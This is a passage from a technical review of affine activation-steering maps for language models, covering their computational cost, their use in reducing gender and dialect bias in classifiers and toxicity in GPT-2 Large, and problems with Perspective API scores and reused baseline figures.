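Applying the full map means multiplying each activation by a d-by-d matrix. At d = 4,096, this takes about 16.8 million multiplications per token per layer, and storing the matrix takes about 34 megabytes at two bytes per number. A model with 7 billion parameters does roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, so a map at one layer adds about 0.25% to the computation. Maps at all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B would add about 8%. A mean shift needs only 4,096 additions per token per layer.

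Using a subspace of 32 directions reduces the computation to about 263,000 multiplications per layer, most of them for projecting the activation into the subspace and back. LLaVA-1.5 still ran at only 81% of its normal speed with ResOT. With 32 directions, the added arithmetic for 16 layers is less than 0.1% of the model's own, so the slowdown probably comes from the overhead of launching many small operations. Memory use rose by only about 8 megabytes.

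An ungated map can run at no extra cost if the activation comes straight out of a linear layer. Suppose that layer computes Wx + c from its input x. Steering its output gives

A(Wx + c) + b = (AW)x + (Ac + b),

so the user can replace W with AW and c with Ac + b once, before generation. Gaintseva and colleagues do this at the output of attention blocks. At the very end of a model, where another linear layer turns the activation into scores for the next token, the user can fold the map into that layer instead. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to read tokens in, so the edited version has to be a separate copy.

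A map applied at constant partial strength can be folded into the weights in the same way, and a mean shift changes only the constant term. A gated map cannot be folded in, because the weights would have to change from token to token.

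## Reducing bias in classifiers built on activations

A classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies can learn to use gender as a clue. It may then, for example, recognise male surgeons more reliably than female ones. One remedy is to steer the activations from one gender's biographies to match those from the other's before training the classifier. Singh and colleagues tested the mean shift and the mean-and-covariance map this way, first on gender and then on dialect.

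### The Bios experiment

Bios is a collection of short biographies from the web, each labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Singh and colleagues turned each biography into a single last-layer activation from BERT-base, GPT-2 or Llama 2 7B. They moved the male activations to match the female ones, then trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) to predict the profession. Their gate, a small neural network, predicted gender with 96.8% accuracy. In preliminary tests, it seemed to make little difference which gender's activations they moved.

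They measured bias with the true-positive-rate gap. For a profession y, this is the average probability that the classifier gives to y for men who truly have that profession, minus the same average for women:

gap(y) = E[P(y | h) | man with profession y] − E[P(y | h) | woman with profession y].

The overall score is the root mean square over all K professions:

√((gap(y₁)² + … + gap(y_K)²) / K).

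Squaring the gaps prevents one in favour of men in one profession from cancelling one in favour of women in another. It also gives large gaps more weight. For example, gaps of 0.3 and 0 in two professions give a score of 0.21, while their plain average is 0.15. All professions count equally, so one with very few women or men in the test data can raise the score by chance. A classifier that ignores the biography has a gap of zero, so the gap means little without the accuracy.

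| Treatment | BERT gap | BERT accuracy | GPT-2 gap | GPT-2 accuracy | Llama 2 gap | Llama 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Post-processing | 0.146 | 74.2% | 0.112 | 62.7% | – | – |
| Mean shift | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Mean-and-covariance map | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

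The post-processing method, by Xian, Yin and Zhao, adjusts a classifier's outputs instead of the activations. It did not converge for Llama 2.

The mean-and-covariance map gave the smallest gap for all three models, cutting it by 40% for BERT, 58% for GPT-2 and 41% for Llama 2. The mean shift cut it by 44% for GPT-2 but only 9% for BERT and 3% for Llama 2. Matching the covariance lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points compared with the mean shift. Singh and colleagues give no error bars, but the advantage is large and appears in all three models.

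The final classifier is linear, and once the means match, no linear classifier can predict gender better than a constant guess. But this guarantee applies to men and women overall, while the gap compares men and women within one profession, which is why the mean shift did so little for BERT and Llama 2. Chest X-ray experiments by He and colleagues showed the same limitation, as the erased attribute stayed detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

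Such a gap can survive the mean shift when the two groups' scores differ in spread. Suppose the classifier's score for "surgeon" now averages 0 for both men and women, but the men's scores spread twice as widely. Male surgeons might then average 4 and female surgeons 2, so a cut-off at 3 would recognise most of the men and miss most of the women. Halving the men's deviations from the mean gives both groups of surgeons an average of 2. The mean-and-covariance map equalises the spread of every linear score at once. It doesn't close the gap completely, because male and female surgeons can differ in ways that the overall spread of men and women doesn't reflect.

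Singh and colleagues also checked whether biographies still clustered by gender, since the proof about neighbour bias covers only average distances. For 1,000 random biographies, they found up to 128 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two activations, and counted how many had the same gender. The mean-and-covariance map reduced the clustering more than the mean shift did, leaving about 52% of the 128 nearest neighbours with the same gender as the biography. A little clustering may remain, because two random biographies share a gender 0.52² + 0.48² = 50.1% of the time. Singh and colleagues put the chance level at 52% because that is the share of biographies about men.

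### The dialect experiment

In Bios, the correlation between gender and profession comes from the web data. For the second experiment, Singh and colleagues controlled the correlation, this time between dialect and sentiment. They used tweets in African-American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE), with positive or negative sentiment inferred from the emojis. Each of their ten subsets was half AAE and half SAE, and half positive and half negative. Across the subsets, the share of AAE tweets that were positive rose from 50% to 95%, while the share of SAE tweets that were positive fell from 50% to 5%.

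The researchers moved Llama 2 7B's activations for Standard American English to match those for African American English, and trained a logistic regression to predict sentiment. The table shows six of the ten subsets.

| AAE tweets that are positive | Gap, no steering | Gap, mean shift | Gap, mean and covariance | Accuracy, no steering | Accuracy, mean shift | Accuracy, mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
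| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| 60% | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 86.5% | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| 70% | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 86.3% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| 80% | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 88.1% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| 90% | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 89.8% | 69.5% | 68.7% |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 90.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |

Without steering, the gap tripled as the imbalance grew. Both maps kept it low up to 90%, but it rose at 95%. Matching the covariance gave no consistent advantage. The mean shift left the smaller gap in seven of the ten subsets, and its accuracy was at least as high in all ten.

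Accuracy falls much more than in Bios. At 95%, both maps reduced it from 90.7% to 64.7%, when guessing would get 50%. The paper's main text calls the effect "moderate" and gives different figures, with accuracy falling from 75.9% to 75.1% in the balanced subset and to 63.5% at 95%. These can't be the same measurements as in the full table of results, where the unsteered accuracy in the balanced subset is 84.5%. The main text also gives no unsteered accuracy for the 95% subset, so a reader would compare 63.5% with 75.9% and see a loss of about 12 points instead of 26. Singh repeats the same figures in the thesis.

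### Why aligning groups removes information about the label

When the label is correlated with the group, some of the difference between the group means comes from the label. Matching the means removes that part too. To see how much, write y = 1 for a positive tweet and y = −1 for a negative one. The covariance between the activation and the label splits into two terms:

Cov(h, y) = E[Cov(h, y | dialect)] + Cov(E[h | dialect], E[y | dialect]).

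The first term is the association between activation and sentiment within each dialect, and the second comes from differences between the dialects' means. Any map that equalises these means sets the second term to zero, and the mean shift leaves the first unchanged.

Suppose one coordinate measures sentiment and nothing else. It averages 1 for positive tweets and −1 for negative ones in both dialects, with a standard deviation of 1. If 95% of AAE tweets and 5% of SAE tweets are positive, the dialect means are 0.9 and −0.9, and the mean shift adds 1.8 to every SAE tweet. Negative SAE tweets then average 0.8, close to the average of 1 for positive AAE tweets, and these two groups make up 95% of the data. The accuracy of the best cut-off on this coordinate falls from 84% to 56%, even though the coordinate contained no information about dialect beyond what sentiment implies.

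If p is the share of AAE tweets that are positive, the mean shift reduces the difference between the average positive and the average negative tweet to 4p(1 − p) times its original size. That is 84% at p = 0.7, 36% at p = 0.9 and 19% at p = 0.95. The difference therefore shrinks only mildly when dialect and sentiment are weakly correlated, but the reduction grows quickly as the correlation gets stronger, roughly as in the experiment.

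The shift can also reverse a bias. In the example, positive SAE tweets end up at an average of 2.8, so the best cut-off correctly identifies 97% of them but only 54% of positive AAE tweets. Before steering, a classifier that used dialect as a clue would have favoured the positive AAE tweets. The root-mean-square gap doesn't show this change of direction. It also understates the reversed gap, at about 0.14, because it averages predicted probabilities, and a logistic regression with so little information gives most tweets a probability near one half. Some of the improvement that Singh and colleagues measured at high imbalance could similarly come from a less confident classifier.

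The example also suggests why covariance matching didn't help. The coordinate's variance is 1 + 4p(1 − p) in both dialects, and this is the same whether 95% or 5% of the tweets are positive. The experiment's design therefore makes the means differ but not the covariances, so matching the covariances too corrects nothing more unless the dialects differ in spread for some other reason. Estimation error may also have contributed. Singh reports adding a small term to the diagonal when too few texts left a covariance singular.

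### Which tweets the accuracy refers to

The test data determine whether the loss of accuracy is a defect. If the test tweets have the same imbalance as the training tweets, dialect is a legitimate clue to sentiment, and a classifier that stops using it will lose accuracy even if it detects sentiment well. If the test tweets are balanced, using dialect hurts accuracy, so removing it should help.

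Singh and colleagues do not state whether their test tweets were balanced or had the same imbalance as the training tweets. Accuracy without steering rises from 84.5% to 90.7% as dialect becomes a better clue, which suggests the test tweets had the same imbalance. On balanced test tweets, growing reliance on dialect should have lowered accuracy.

On that reading, part of the 26-point loss is intended. Dialect doesn't help in the balanced subset, so the 84.5% accuracy there roughly shows how well the classifier can do from sentiment alone. By that estimate, about 6 points of the loss come from removing the dialect clue, and the other 20 come from damage to the information about sentiment.

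Even this doesn't show how the steered classifier would perform on balanced data. In the one-coordinate example, the cut-off that classifies 56% of the imbalanced tweets correctly would classify 76% of balanced ones correctly, because the kinds of tweet that the shift pushes together would make up only half of the data. The accuracy loss in the table is therefore good evidence that aligning whole groups substantially reduces accuracy when group and label are strongly correlated, but a poor estimate of the loss when they are not.

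Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, used the more informative design to test erasure methods. They trained classifiers to identify professors in Bios, varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being male in the training data, and tested on biographies without that correlation. They compared LEACE with their own method, SPLICE, which also equalises the group means but preserves the covariance between the activations and the profession label. By the decomposition above, SPLICE can do this only by strengthening the association between activations and profession within each gender. As the correlation in the training data grew, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the combination of gender and profession where it was lowest.

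Holstege and colleagues prove that if someone retrains a logistic regression without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), all erasure projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions. Keeping the label covariance therefore helps only when the classifier is regularised, as in their experiment, or when nobody retrains it.

Simai and colleagues point out that no method can erase all of a concept and preserve all of the content worth keeping if the two are correlated, because that content reveals something about the concept. Results on Bios suggest that existing methods often lose more content than this requires. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* deletes directions. When it kept 50 directions instead of 200, the accuracy of a gender classifier fell from 56.8% to 54.0%, while profession accuracy fell from 68.5% to 54.2%. Simai and colleagues trained a nonlinear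 network that kept about 74% profession accuracy on BERT activations with gender accuracy at around 56%. These studies measure how well a classifier can recover gender, not whether a profession classifier treats men and women alike.

### Turning steered activations into edited biographies

*Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) converted steered activations back into text to show what the map had changed, which is hard to interpret as numbers. Each biography was encoded with GTR-base, a model that represents a whole text as one vector, and the mean-and-covariance map was applied to that vector. A second model, trained to reconstruct texts from their vectors, then drafted a biography from the steered vector. It encoded the draft, compared the two vectors, and revised the text up to 20 times.

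The map changed the apparent gender of most biographies. Human annotators judged that 86% of the biographies edited from male to female described a woman, compared with 10% of the originals. Of those edited from female to male, 82% seemed to describe a man, compared with 3% of the originals, though the annotators found these edited versions harder to read than the unedited texts.

The edits changed more than pronouns. In edits from male to female, words such as "maternal" and "domestic" became more common, and doctors' titles often changed from "Dr." to "Ms." In edits from female to male, "developer" became more common. Avitan and colleagues compared the edited texts with biographies reconstructed the same way without steering, so reconstruction alone is unlikely to explain these patterns, although it does introduce errors. The patterns fit the argument about correlated labels, because the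 map moves activations along every direction in which the average man's biography differs from the average woman's, and occupation is one of the differences.

Avitan and colleagues then added the edited biographies to the training data of a profession classifier, to weaken the link between gender and profession. This approach doesn't require steering activations once the classifier is in use. They also tried an overshooting version of the map, which moves activations past the target mean by twice the difference in means.

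| Training data | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.4% | 0.143 |
| Reconstructed biographies only, no steering | 81.5% | 0.137 |
| Biographies without gender words | 85.3% | 0.112 |
| Original plus LEACE edits | 86.6% | 0.130 |
| Original plus mean-and-covariance edits | 86.1% | 0.121 |
| Original plus overshooting edits | 85.8% | 0.106 |

Adding the mean-and-covariance edits reduced the gap by 15%, a much smaller improvement than steering the activations gave in the experiment of Singh and colleagues. Only the overshooting version reduced bias more than deleting gender words did, though Avitan and colleagues claim this for the added texts in general. That version also made the most stereotyped edits. For example, it turned a male lawyer's biography, which named no speciality, into that of a woman who practised family law and child custody. The comparison also lacks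 a classifier trained on the originals plus unsteered reconstructions, which would show how much of the improvement comes from having a larger and more varied training set.

### Bias in generated text

The results so far all concern classifiers, for which the direction of the move matters little. Moving a language model's activations from male to female makes it write about women instead of men, possibly in just as stereotyped a way. Singh and colleagues' experiment on generated text addressed toxicity rather than gender bias.

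Several later papers steer gender during generation, mostly to answer other questions. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) looked for side effects of steering. They fitted the mean-and-covariance map to male and female biographies, then gave the model the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences. They compared its continuations with and without the map, using the same random draws for both so that any difference came from the map. Gender steering changed continuations that had nothing to do with gender, because one different word early on alters the text that follows.

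Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, tested whether a biography regenerated after gender steering keeps the person's profession. They found that reusing the random draws did not ensure this, and proposed a method that carries over the profession. Simai and colleagues also steer gender in text from Llama 2 7B. These experiments aim to change the gender expressed in the text, which is not the same as reducing bias.

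The experiment closest to measuring bias in a model's own predictions used erasure. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They gave each profession a stereotype score for how strongly stereotypes link it to men, and a factual score for how strongly the word itself indicates a man, as "waiter" does and "waitress" does not. In Llama 2 7B, each additional point on the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6. After erasure with LEACE, the factor was 0.85, so the stereotype had almost no influence. The factor for the factual score fell only from 15.7 to 12.1. In Llama 3 8B, however, that factor fell from 19.0 to 7.7, so erasure also removed much of the information the model needs to choose the right pronoun for a waitress.

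Holstege and colleagues did not include a steering map in this comparison, and LEACE's success is weak evidence that one would reduce bias. Moving male activations to the female class should make "she" more likely for all professions, but "he" could still be more likely for a plumber than for a nurse, leaving the stereotype as strong as before.

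## Reducing toxicity in generated text

A classifier only has to label steered activations, but a language model has to generate text from them, and each word it chooses becomes part of the input for the next. Singh and colleagues tested both maps on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The mean-and-covariance map reduced toxicity more than the mean shift did. It also changed the model more, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of matching the covariance from the effect of intervening more strongly.

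### The experiment on GPT-2 Large

Singh and colleagues fitted the maps on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, using the activation at each comment's last token. At each generation step, they applied the map to the last layer's activation only if the nearer-mean gate selected it.

The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a beginning and a continuation. Singh and colleagues used 10,000 non-toxic beginnings and had the model write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. The Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gave every generated continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

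Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The second measure, toxicity probability, needs more care. Singh and colleagues describe it as the share of continuations that score above 0.5. But their figures for the unsteered model are identical to those of Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Goodtriever*, who counted the prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5. That is a much larger number. If all prompts were equally risky, a toxicity probability of 25% would mean that only 1.1% of single continuations were toxic. (If some prompts are riskier than others, the share is higher.)

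To check that the text was still fluent, Singh and colleagues measured its perplexity under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. A value of 25 means that the model predicted the text as well, on average, as if each token were one of 25 equally likely options. The table lists the two maps and the other methods that Singh and colleagues compared them with. The figures for those other methods come from Pozzobon and colleagues.

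| Method | What it adds to GPT-2 Large | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 |
| PPLM | Gradient steps during generation | 0.38 | 0.24 | 32.58 |
| Mean shift | One vector | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 |
| Mean-and-covariance map | One matrix and one vector | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |
| DAPT | Further training on non-toxic text | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.27 |
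| GeDi | A trained guide model | 0.24 | 0.06 | 48.12 |
| UDDIA | Optimisation during generation | 0.24 | 0.04 | 26.83 |
| Goodtriever | A searchable store of labelled comments | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27.11 |
| DExperts | Two further trained models | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.15 |

The mean shift cut expected maximum toxicity by 15%, and the full map cut it by 26%. They cut toxicity probability more, by 36% and 64% respectively. Both maps made the text somewhat less fluent, and the full map also made it slightly more repetitive, with distinct words per token falling from 0.58 to 0.54.

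The full map came close to DAPT, which retrains the whole model. UDDIA, Goodtriever and DExperts reduced toxicity clearly more than either map and produced more fluent text than the full map. Singh and colleagues reply that all the competing methods need either fine-tuning or gradients during generation. This isn't true of Goodtriever, which leaves the model unchanged and looks up similar passages in a store of toxic and non-toxic comments. However, it has to search that store at every step, whereas an affine map takes one matrix multiplication.

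### Why an affine map is weaker than the best alternatives

GPT-2 turns the last layer's activation directly into a score for every token, so the effect of each map on the next word is easy to write down. A token's score is wᵀh, where w is that token's row of the output matrix, and its probability is proportional to exp(wᵀh). The mean shift adds μ1 − μ0 to h. Before rescaling, it therefore multiplies the token's probability by

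exp(wᵀ(μ1 − μ0)),

which doesn't depend on the text so far. At the last layer, then, the mean shift amounts to a fixed list of weights, one for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. It can make a swear word rarer, but it can't treat a harmless word differently depending on what came before, except when the gate turns the whole list on or off.

The full map multiplies the probability by

exp(wᵀ[(μ1 − μ0) + (A − I)(h − μ0)]).

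This factor depends on h, so the same word can become rarer in one context and more common in another, but the dependence is still linear in a single activation.

Goodtriever and DExperts also work by changing the scores. Goodtriever adds α(z⁺ − z⁻) to them, where z⁺ comes from the non-toxic comments most similar to the text so far, z⁻ comes from the most similar toxic comments, and α sets the strength of the correction. DExperts instead gets z⁺ and z⁻ from two extra language models, one trained on non-toxic text and one on toxic text. These corrections can adapt to the context much more closely than an affine map can, which may explain most of their advantage. Singh and colleagues also list the linearity of their maps as a limitation.

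Goodtriever needs surprisingly little data. When Pozzobon and colleagues varied the size of both stores, expected maximum toxicity never rose above 0.26. But with a small toxic store, the text became repetitive. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so perplexity alone would not reveal the problem and has to be read together with diversity. In their main comparison of methods, for example, a version of DExperts had the lowest perplexity, 23.11, but unusually low diversity.

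### Steering without the gate

In an appendix, Singh and colleagues removed the gate and applied each map at every step. They also measured each model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. This differs from the perplexity of the output because it measures how well the steered model predicts text that people wrote.

| Map | Gate | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
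|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Mean shift | Yes | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| Mean and covariance | Yes | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean shift | No | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
| Mean and covariance | No | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

Without the gate, the full map reduced expected maximum toxicity to 0.17, lower than any method in the first table. But perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 22.6 to 54.0, so the model typically gave the correct next word a probability 2.4 times smaller. Singh and colleagues left this version out of their main comparison because they wanted a method that changes ordinary text as little as possible.

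The perplexity of the output rose much less, to 36.44, which is still lower than GeDi's. A model that has become bad at predicting many ordinary words can still write quite fluently using the words to which it gives high probability, so damage that shows up in perplexity on WikiText-2 may not show up in the perplexity of the output.

The WikiText-2 results also allow a rough estimate of how often the gate opens on ordinary text. Log perplexity is an average over the words of the text, and steering one position at the last layer does not affect predictions at other positions. If the map does as much harm at the positions the gate selects as elsewhere, the share of positions selected is the rise in log perplexity with the gate divided by the rise without it. This gives 12% for the mean shift and 8% for the full map. Both use the same gate, and rounding in the published figures could explain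 the difference. Removing the gate therefore probably meant steering about ten times as many positions in ordinary text.

The two middle rows of steered results weaken the case for covariance matching. The ungated mean shift reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.28 with a WikiText-2 perplexity of 23.65, while the gated full map reached 0.29 with a perplexity of 24.2. Someone with only the mean shift could therefore get nearly the same result by applying it more often, without the gate.

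The gated comparison has the same problem, because the full map also moves source activations further, on average, than the mean shift. Some of the full map's lower toxicity could come from this extra movement rather than from a better match to the non-toxic class.

Some evidence does favour matching the covariance, though. Linear interpolation between the gated and ungated mean-shift results suggests that a mean shift with an output perplexity of 30.7, the same as the gated full map's, would have an expected maximum toxicity of 0.30 and a toxicity probability of 0.13. The gated full map scored 0.29 and 0.09. By this estimate, matching the covariance barely changes the average toxicity of each prompt's worst continuation, but fewer prompts produce a continuation that crosses the 0.5 threshold. With 10,000 prompts, sampling noise is too small to explain the difference between 0.13 and 0.09.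 However, the linear relationship is a guess, and the comparison on WikiText-2 perplexity favours the mean shift.

### A comparison at equal strength

A test to settle the question would run both maps at a range of strengths, with the same layer, fitting texts and gate. The range for the mean shift would have to extend beyond full strength. Plotting toxicity against perplexity would then give a curve for each map, and the better map is the one with lower toxicity at the same perplexity. The test should use both kinds of perplexity, since they conflict in the existing results.

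A simpler test would match how far the activations move. The mean shift travels as far as the full map, on average over the source class, at a strength of

√(1 + (Bures distance)² / ‖μ1 − μ0‖²).

This is 1.2 in the two-coordinate worked example. But moves of equal length can change the token scores by very different amounts, so matching perplexity is better.

It would also help to test the mean shift with a single rescaling. If it did as well as the full map, the benefit would come from the overall spread of the activations, and there would be no need to estimate the 819,840 distinct covariance entries for GPT-2 Large's 1,280 coordinates.

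*GAPS* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test whether gates help, plotting toxicity against perplexity for Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B. At the same toxicity, both of the existing gates it tests, including the gradual gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, gave lower perplexity than steering every token. Adding the paper's own gates, which act on separate coordinates of the activation, kept perplexity the same or lowered it further.

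The number of steered tokens has a large effect by itself. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) found this with toxicity steering on Llama 3.1 8B. The perplexity of the model's answers to everyday instructions was 23.0 without steering, 27.2 with steering at 20% of tokens, 33.5 at 50%, 44.1 at 80% and 48.6 at 100%. The answers also became more repetitive. If one map is applied to a few tokens and another to all of them, the number of tokens could therefore explain much of the difference in results.

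The ablation of ResOT in *From Suppression to Repair* comes closer to a fair test because both maps acted in the same subspace. However, it concerned hallucination rather than toxicity, and it didn't equalise how strongly the two maps changed the activations.

### Later papers that reuse the results

Several papers list the two maps as baselines for toxicity but show no sign of having rerun them. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (Jiang, So and colleagues, 2025) compares them with FLORAIN, a nonlinear map trained to bring activations into an ellipsoid around the desirable ones. All twelve of its figures for the two maps match those of Singh and colleagues, and it describes no rerun. Jiang, So and colleagues almost certainly copied the numbers, because the continuations are random samples and a new run would be very unlikely to give perplexities of exactly 28.00 and 30.70 again.

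The same twelve figures appear in *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025), which presents another affine map, RADIANT. It moves the activations to the nearest Gaussian that a linear classifier would accept as desirable with high probability, rather than matching the mean and covariance of the non-toxic class.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output |
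|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 |
| Mean-and-covariance map | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.70 |
| Inference-time intervention | 0.31 | 0.12 | 33.12 |
| FLORAIN | 0.27 | 0.10 | 28.11 |
| RADIANT | 0.27 | 0.09 | 27.10 |

Inference-time intervention shifts the outputs of selected attention heads along fixed directions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that FLORAIN reduces toxicity more than the other methods that need no fine-tuning. FLORAIN does have the lowest expected maximum toxicity among them, but the mean-and-covariance map has a slightly lower toxicity probability. Both new methods produced more fluent text than the full map. The perplexity comparison is more reliable than the toxicity comparison because GPT-2 XL, which is used to measure perplexity, doesn't change from year to year.

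These papers therefore add no independent evidence about the two maps. All their toxicity results for the full map come from one experiment on a 2019 model.

Work on newer models has mostly used other baselines. *LinEAS* compares its method with six others on four models, *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) compares several methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* uses those two models and Qwen 2.5 7B. None lists the full map among its toxicity baselines. The omission from *LinEAS* has a practical reason, since its comparison uses only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences for fitting, far too few to estimate a full covariance.

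A search found no toxicity test of the full map on any model released in 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. Without such a test, there is no good basis for assuming that the GPT-2 results carry over to current models, which are far larger and have usually already been trained to avoid toxic answers.

### The Perspective scores

Copying toxicity figures from one paper to another is risky because Jigsaw has retrained the model behind the Perspective API several times, often without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. In RealToxicityPrompts, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic in 2020 but 11,676 did in February 2023, a fall of 46% (the paper gives 49%). Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic, so the selection of non-toxic prompts that Singh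 and colleagues used is still sound.

The scores of detoxification methods also changed. Only months after UDDIA's paper was accepted at a conference, rescoring its published continuations lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 0.332 to 0.236. This drop of about 0.10, due entirely to the scoring, is as large as the whole improvement Singh and colleagues report for the full map.

They avoided the worst of the problem by taking their baselines from *Goodtriever*, for which Pozzobon and colleagues had rescored the older continuations. But they seem to have also taken the figures for unsteered GPT-2 from there, since all six match. If Jigsaw updated its model before they scored their own continuations, the update could account for part of the drop from 0.39 to 0.29. The comparison between the two maps is more reliable if they scored both at about the same time.

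Mixing old and new scores can even reverse a result. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports an expected maximum toxicity of 0.385 for unsteered GPT-2 Large and 0.428 for DAPT, which would mean that training on non-toxic text made the model more toxic. *Goodtriever*, in which both scores come from the same period, reports 0.39 for the unsteered model and 0.27 for DAPT. The 2025 paper apparently combines a recent score for GPT-2 with an old one for DAPT.

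Soon nobody will be able to correct such mistakes by rescoring with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the API will close after 31 December 2026, and users will get no help moving to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts. Researchers can use these to check how closely another classifier agrees with Perspective, but not to score new continuations.

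Even a stable Perspective score would be hard to interpret. Hartmann and colleagues point out that it doesn't correspond to how severe a comment is, how common such comments are, or how many people would object to it, so a fall from 0.39 to 0.29 doesn't mean that harm fell by a quarter. The API also scores each text without its context. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. A steered model could therefore lower its score by writing less about some groups of people, and none of the measures in the GPT-2 experiment would detect this.

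The maps and the score are also connected through Jigsaw. Singh and colleagues fitted the maps to labelled comments from a Jigsaw competition, so the maps may partly reflect what Jigsaw's annotators tended to flag. Ratings from people who read the continuations with their prompts would be a more independent check, but Singh and colleagues did not collect any.

The newer papers mostly score toxicity with an openly available classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Its weights are fixed, so anyone can reproduce a score years later. Some papers also use Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge the text, which gives a partial check on the classifier. These scores aren't comparable with Perspective's, so a new test of the two maps would need new scores for the unsteered model and every baseline.

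A fixed classifier is also easier to train against. To give its own method a strong competitor, *LinEAS* deliberately used the same classifier to provide the reward for fine-tuning and to grade the final text. It also set aside the toxicity results of two other methods that had damaged the models too much, because a model that produces random sentences would also have low toxicity.

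## Simpler and richer maps used since

Estimating a full covariance for each class takes more texts than most steering projects collect. Shrinkage and small subspaces, as in ResOT, reduce this problem without changing the map. Other researchers have changed the map. Some ignore correlations between coordinates so that they need fewer texts. Some split each class into clusters, because a single mean and covariance may describe it poorly. Others try to change one concept without shifting the rest of the distribution.

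### Matching each coordinate separately

A simpler map ignores correlations and matches the mean and spread of each coordinate separately. It needs only a slope and an offset per coordinate, or 8,192 numbers per layer in Llama 2 7B, whereas two full covariances have 16.8 million distinct entries. If the activations are Gaussian and both classes have the same spread, sampling error in slopes estimated from n texts per class moves a source activation by an average squared distance of about 1/n of the class's total variance. With a hundred texts per class, this error is about 1%, regardless of the number of coordinates. The full map would need about 204,800 texts per class to reach the same error.

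*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* uses a map of this kind, called Linear-AcT (for linear activation transport). For one coordinate, it takes equally many values from source and target texts, sorts both lists, and pairs them by rank: smallest with smallest, and so on up. The texts themselves don't have to correspond. In one dimension, pairing by rank is the optimal transport between the two samples, and Linear-AcT fits a straight line to the pairs by least squares:

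ω = Σ ãᵢb̃ᵢ / Σ ãᵢ², β = (target mean) − ω × (source mean).

Here ãᵢ and b̃ᵢ are the i-th smallest source and target values, each minus the mean of its list. A source value a goes to ωa + β.

Suppose the source values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the target values are 1, 1, 2 and 4. The means are 5 and 2, and the centred lists are (−3, −1, 1, 3) and (−1, −1, 0, 2). So ω = 10/20 = 0.5 and β = −0.5, and the map sends the source values to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

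The closed formula for Gaussians would instead give a slope of σ1/σ0, which is 0.55 here. The two are easy to confuse, and the paper warns against doing so. They are related by

ω = r × σ1/σ0,

where r is the correlation between the two sorted lists (0.91 in the example). Since r is at most 1, Linear-AcT never gives a coordinate more spread than the target has. It gives exactly as much only if the two distributions have the same shape, so that r = 1. In the example, the steered values have a variance of 1.25 and the target values 1.5.

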